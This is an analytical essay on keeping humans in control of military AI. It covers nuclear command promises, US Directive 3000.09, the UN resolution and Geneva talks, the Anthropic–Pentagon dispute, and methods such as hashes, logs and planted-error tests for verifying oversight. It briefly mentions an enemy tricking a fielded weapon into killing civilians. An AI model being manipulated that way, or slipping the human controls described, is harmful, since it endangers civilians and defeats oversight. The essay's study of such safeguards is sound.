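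In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in making a nearly identical promise in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China accepted a narrower principle on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention the warnings on which a leader would base that decision. Russia seems to have made no comparable public promise. According to Yarynich, Russia's Perimeter system leaves the final step to officers in a bunker, but Russia has not promised to keep them there.

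NORAD's response to the false alarms of June 1980 would have met all these promises of human control, since officers assessed the warnings and no computer could have launched a weapon. The promises are worthwhile because they rule out a machine starting a nuclear war by itself, but they still allow a President to order a launch because of a false warning.

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. These safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision. The section is part of an enacted law, but its title, as recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory, calls it a "sense of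 Congress", a label Congress normally uses for an opinion that nobody can enforce.

Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final decision. On that reading, the Air Force could let one program merge all its sensor data into a single score, as long as a person then decided how to respond.

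In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger draft rule, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed to ban in a separate bill.

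The House passed its own version of the act in July, but the Senate has not voted on the committee's draft. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that negotiators were still working on a compromise at the end of November.

### The UN resolution on nuclear command

The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command for the first time on 1 December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls for "human control and oversight" of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until countries eliminate those weapons. The sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons.

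The United States and Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that none of the nuclear-weapon states voted for it. Like other Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation and is not binding, and the governments that supported it have no nuclear command systems to keep under control.

The American vote is puzzling, because the United States had already promised something very similar. The clearest explanation it gave was for a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The US delegation said that this text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* finds the nuclear vote consistent with the same outlook. The wording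 may also have mattered, though this is a guess, since the American promise covers only critical actions while the resolution covers whole communications systems.

The nuclear resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). It set up no inspections and no new body, so a government that objects to a global regime must be worried about what the resolution might lead to.

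### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on conventional weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 directive that the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are legal in the United States. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

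The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on these weapons quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" with no single level for every case. The directive's wording therefore does not require a human in the loop. A commander could satisfy it by judging that a weapon is safe to switch on in a certain area for an hour, even if nobody approves each shot.

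Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. They check the design, the test results and the legal advice. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis seem to fall into this group, though their makers would still have to meet the directive's standards for testing and design.

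The directive does not apply to mines, cyber operations or equipment that isn't a weapon, so it does not cover a missile-warning computer or a language model that recommends targets to a planner.

The next table applies current American rules to earlier failures. The directive did not exist when the four American failures took place, and it has never bound India.

| Failure | What people did | Most relevant requirement | Would it have helped? |
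|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarms, June 1980 | Officers assessed false numbers | Human in the loop | No, there already was one |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | The captain ordered the shot | Human judgement over force | No, he exercised it and was wrong |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The crew had a minute to decide | Realistic testing | Perhaps, but testers had already found the fault |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | An officer ordered launchers to ready | Clear controls for switching functions on and off | Probably, if he did not mean to fire |
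| BrahMos, 2022 | A crew failed to stop an unsafe act | Safeguards against unintended launch | Probably, if the design needed a second action |

A person was already involved in all of these failures. The requirements most likely to have helped are those for tests, displays and switches, which get much less public debate than whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill.

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have become public by late November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while ensuring that systems in service are "robust, steerable, controllable". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned the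 Secretary of Defense that a hurried revision could lead to more friendly fire. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians so that the host country would expel American forces.

The Senate committee's draft would make the directive's review procedure law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it on its own. It would also require a way for operators to intervene or stop the system, and records of how each weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NORAD had no such record of its computer faults until June 1980.

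### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to set its own limits on how the Pentagon used its language model, Claude. The Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

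Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed for defence. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude this way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

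NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The Pentagon has a serious argument about accountability. Voters can remove a President but not the head of a company, and an army cannot plan well if its suppliers may withdraw permission during a war. Anthropic's argument was about reliability, which a developer often understands better than its customer. The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if American law set a clear limit, but "any lawful use" includes fully autonomous weapons that have passed the directive's review.

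OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That protection depends on a policy that the Pentagon was ordered to rewrite three months later. Anthropic's restriction did not depend on Pentagon policy, but it bound only Anthropic's customers, and another supplier could replace the company.

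Neither company's terms would have prevented any of the failures in the table, since none of those failures involved a language model. The terms also allow a model to advise a person who then orders an attack, which is the more likely use in the near future.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

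The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure. The parties agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding agreement was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

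The result is modest because any party can still block the experts' work in 2028, but the group now has to produce a text. Some observers and former military officials have suggested leaving the convention and negotiating elsewhere. Countries did this to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons might also stay out of a similar treaty on them.

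### Prohibition, limits or existing law

The Red Cross wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that directly target people. It wants limits on the rest. A ban would be clearer than a phrase such as "appropriate levels", and it would not depend on each government's opinion of its own tests. The case for a ban is strongest for weapons aimed at people, because the program would have to recognize a surrendering soldier or a farmer carrying a rifle.

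The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not apply to Patriot, which is meant to attack missiles and aircraft. But Patriot can still kill people by mistake, as it did when it shot down a friendly Tornado and F/A-18. The proposal would have to address that danger by limiting where and for how long crews may use automatic mode.

Directive 3000.09 and the Senate draft require different amounts of human judgement for different uses of weapons. A ship could defend itself automatically against a missile, while an attack in a city would need much closer supervision. This approach suits the variety of weapons better than a single rule, but it lets each armed force decide, usually in secret, how much supervision is enough.

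Governments that oppose a new treaty argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and take precautions, whatever equipment they use. These governments say careful testing and legal review can show whether a weapon can meet these requirements, and a treaty might ban one that would have spared civilians. Supporters also stress speed. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

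That position relies on thorough tests, and the US government is making them harder to do. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its independent testing office by two-thirds. In a memorandum signed on 28 September, Hegseth asked for legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memorandum also bars repeated safety reviews for the same system and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. This is reasonable if reviewers recognize material changes, but at Dhahran the Army did not treat a hundred hours of continuous running as a material change.

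Drones have caused an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. Yet Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol in Geneva, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which suggests that an army can depend on drones and still see some advantage in common limits.

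### Approval in name only

Critics of human-control rules object that a person who approves a machine's advice within seconds does not control the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza. The magazine's anonymous sources said they knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using a program to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

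If the sources were right, 1,000 recommendations would have included about 100 mistakes. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each recommendation would finish in five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, it would take a week of nonstop work. A commander who wants hundreds of targets a day therefore needs many more people to check them properly, but the commander can comply with a rule that requires only human approval without adding staff.

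The time an officer spends on a decision is an imperfect measure of human control, because control also depends on evidence from separate sources and permission to refuse. An officer can sensibly reject a missile report in five seconds if a second sensor shows an empty sky. Another might study a recommendation for an hour and learn nothing, because every document he has came from the same program.

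Supporters of automatic weapons reply that requiring human approval may lead to more deaths because people react more slowly. Suppose an air-defence system faces ten missiles. In automatic mode, it stops nine but also shoots down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. When a person must approve each shot, it stops seven and hits no friendly aircraft. If each missile that gets through kills five people on average, seven people die in automatic mode and fifteen die with human approval. If each kills an average of 0.5 people, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5. The totals are equal when each missile kills one person on average.

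The argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person is sound for a ship or a crowded base under missile attack if the assumed error rates are right. In practice, a commander will not know those rates, and the enemy may change them by sending decoys. The argument also assumes that the choice is between a fast machine and a slow person, but better displays or another sensor could help the person decide faster.

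Ground combat is a harder case for both sides of this argument. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorized his men to fire at what radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy. They hit the wrong position, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still decide, because a program compares patterns and cannot judge what people intend.

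Ramos's own case shows that human judgement can fail even with experienced soldiers and several sources. It better supports his argument about responsibility, since he immediately told his commander that the decision was his. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as the open ocean or structured airspace. But airspace isn't always simple enough. Flight 655 was in an established air corridor and the Tornado was returning to its base when they were shot down.

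The argument from speed is much weaker for nuclear weapons, since a faster launch does not stop the warheads already on their way.

### How anyone could check

A government may not know whether its own forces follow its rules. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memorandum that lacks the force of an instruction. But the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten positions, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

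Rival governments have difficulty checking whether each other's weapons require human approval to fire. Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval may look exactly like one that does not. The owner can convert one into the other with a software update or even a switch. The Patriot air defense system, for example, has one mode that fires automatically and another that requires an operator's approval.

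Engineers could at least detect a change in the software with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. Suppose testers approve a program and give its hash to an inspector. A year later, the inspector calculates the hash of the program in the weapon. If the two hashes match, the program is the version the testers approved, and the inspector has not had to read any secret code.

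The inspector must calculate the hash on trusted equipment, because altered software could display the old hash. A match does not show whether the approved version was safe or which mode the crew selected. Each legitimate update needs a new hash and new tests, which is a burden for software that changes as often as Patriot's did in 1991.

The Pentagon has begun to require some of the necessary records for its own use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in effect since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical code. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used. These records would help an investigator trace a fault, but they do not show how a crew will use the finished weapon.

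A log of each attack could help show whether a person controlled the weapon, by recording the sensor data, the program's recommendation, the operator's action and the time between them. In 2013 Mark Gubrud, a physicist, and Jürgen Altmann, a specialist in disarmament technology, proposed that armies keep such logs secret but deposit their hashes, short codes computed from the contents, with a treaty organization. If another country later alleged that a weapon had acted alone, the owner could release the log for that attack, and comparing it with the hash would show whether anyone had altered it since. This check would not detect a log that was false from the beginning.

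Armed forces could also measure human control directly. During exercises, supervisors could mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones operators reject. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, an operator who catches all of 60 planted errors probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors of that kind. Supervisors would also quickly spot an operator who approves everything. The test has to include plausible mistakes, and operators may be more alert in an exercise than after a week of fighting.

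A mechanical lock is easier to inspect than a program. If current cannot reach the launcher until a person closes a switch, an inspector can trace the wire, and no software update can bypass the switch. The switch would prevent a program from firing by itself, but it would not stop a person from closing it too quickly.

None of these methods suits nuclear command very well. An inspector who followed a warning from the satellite to the President would learn where people control the system and where an enemy could break it. Governments are unlikely to allow that, so their rivals cannot verify a promise to keep a human in the loop. Exchanging data on missile launches would reveal less and could help officers clear up a false alarm. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to do this at a joint centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.
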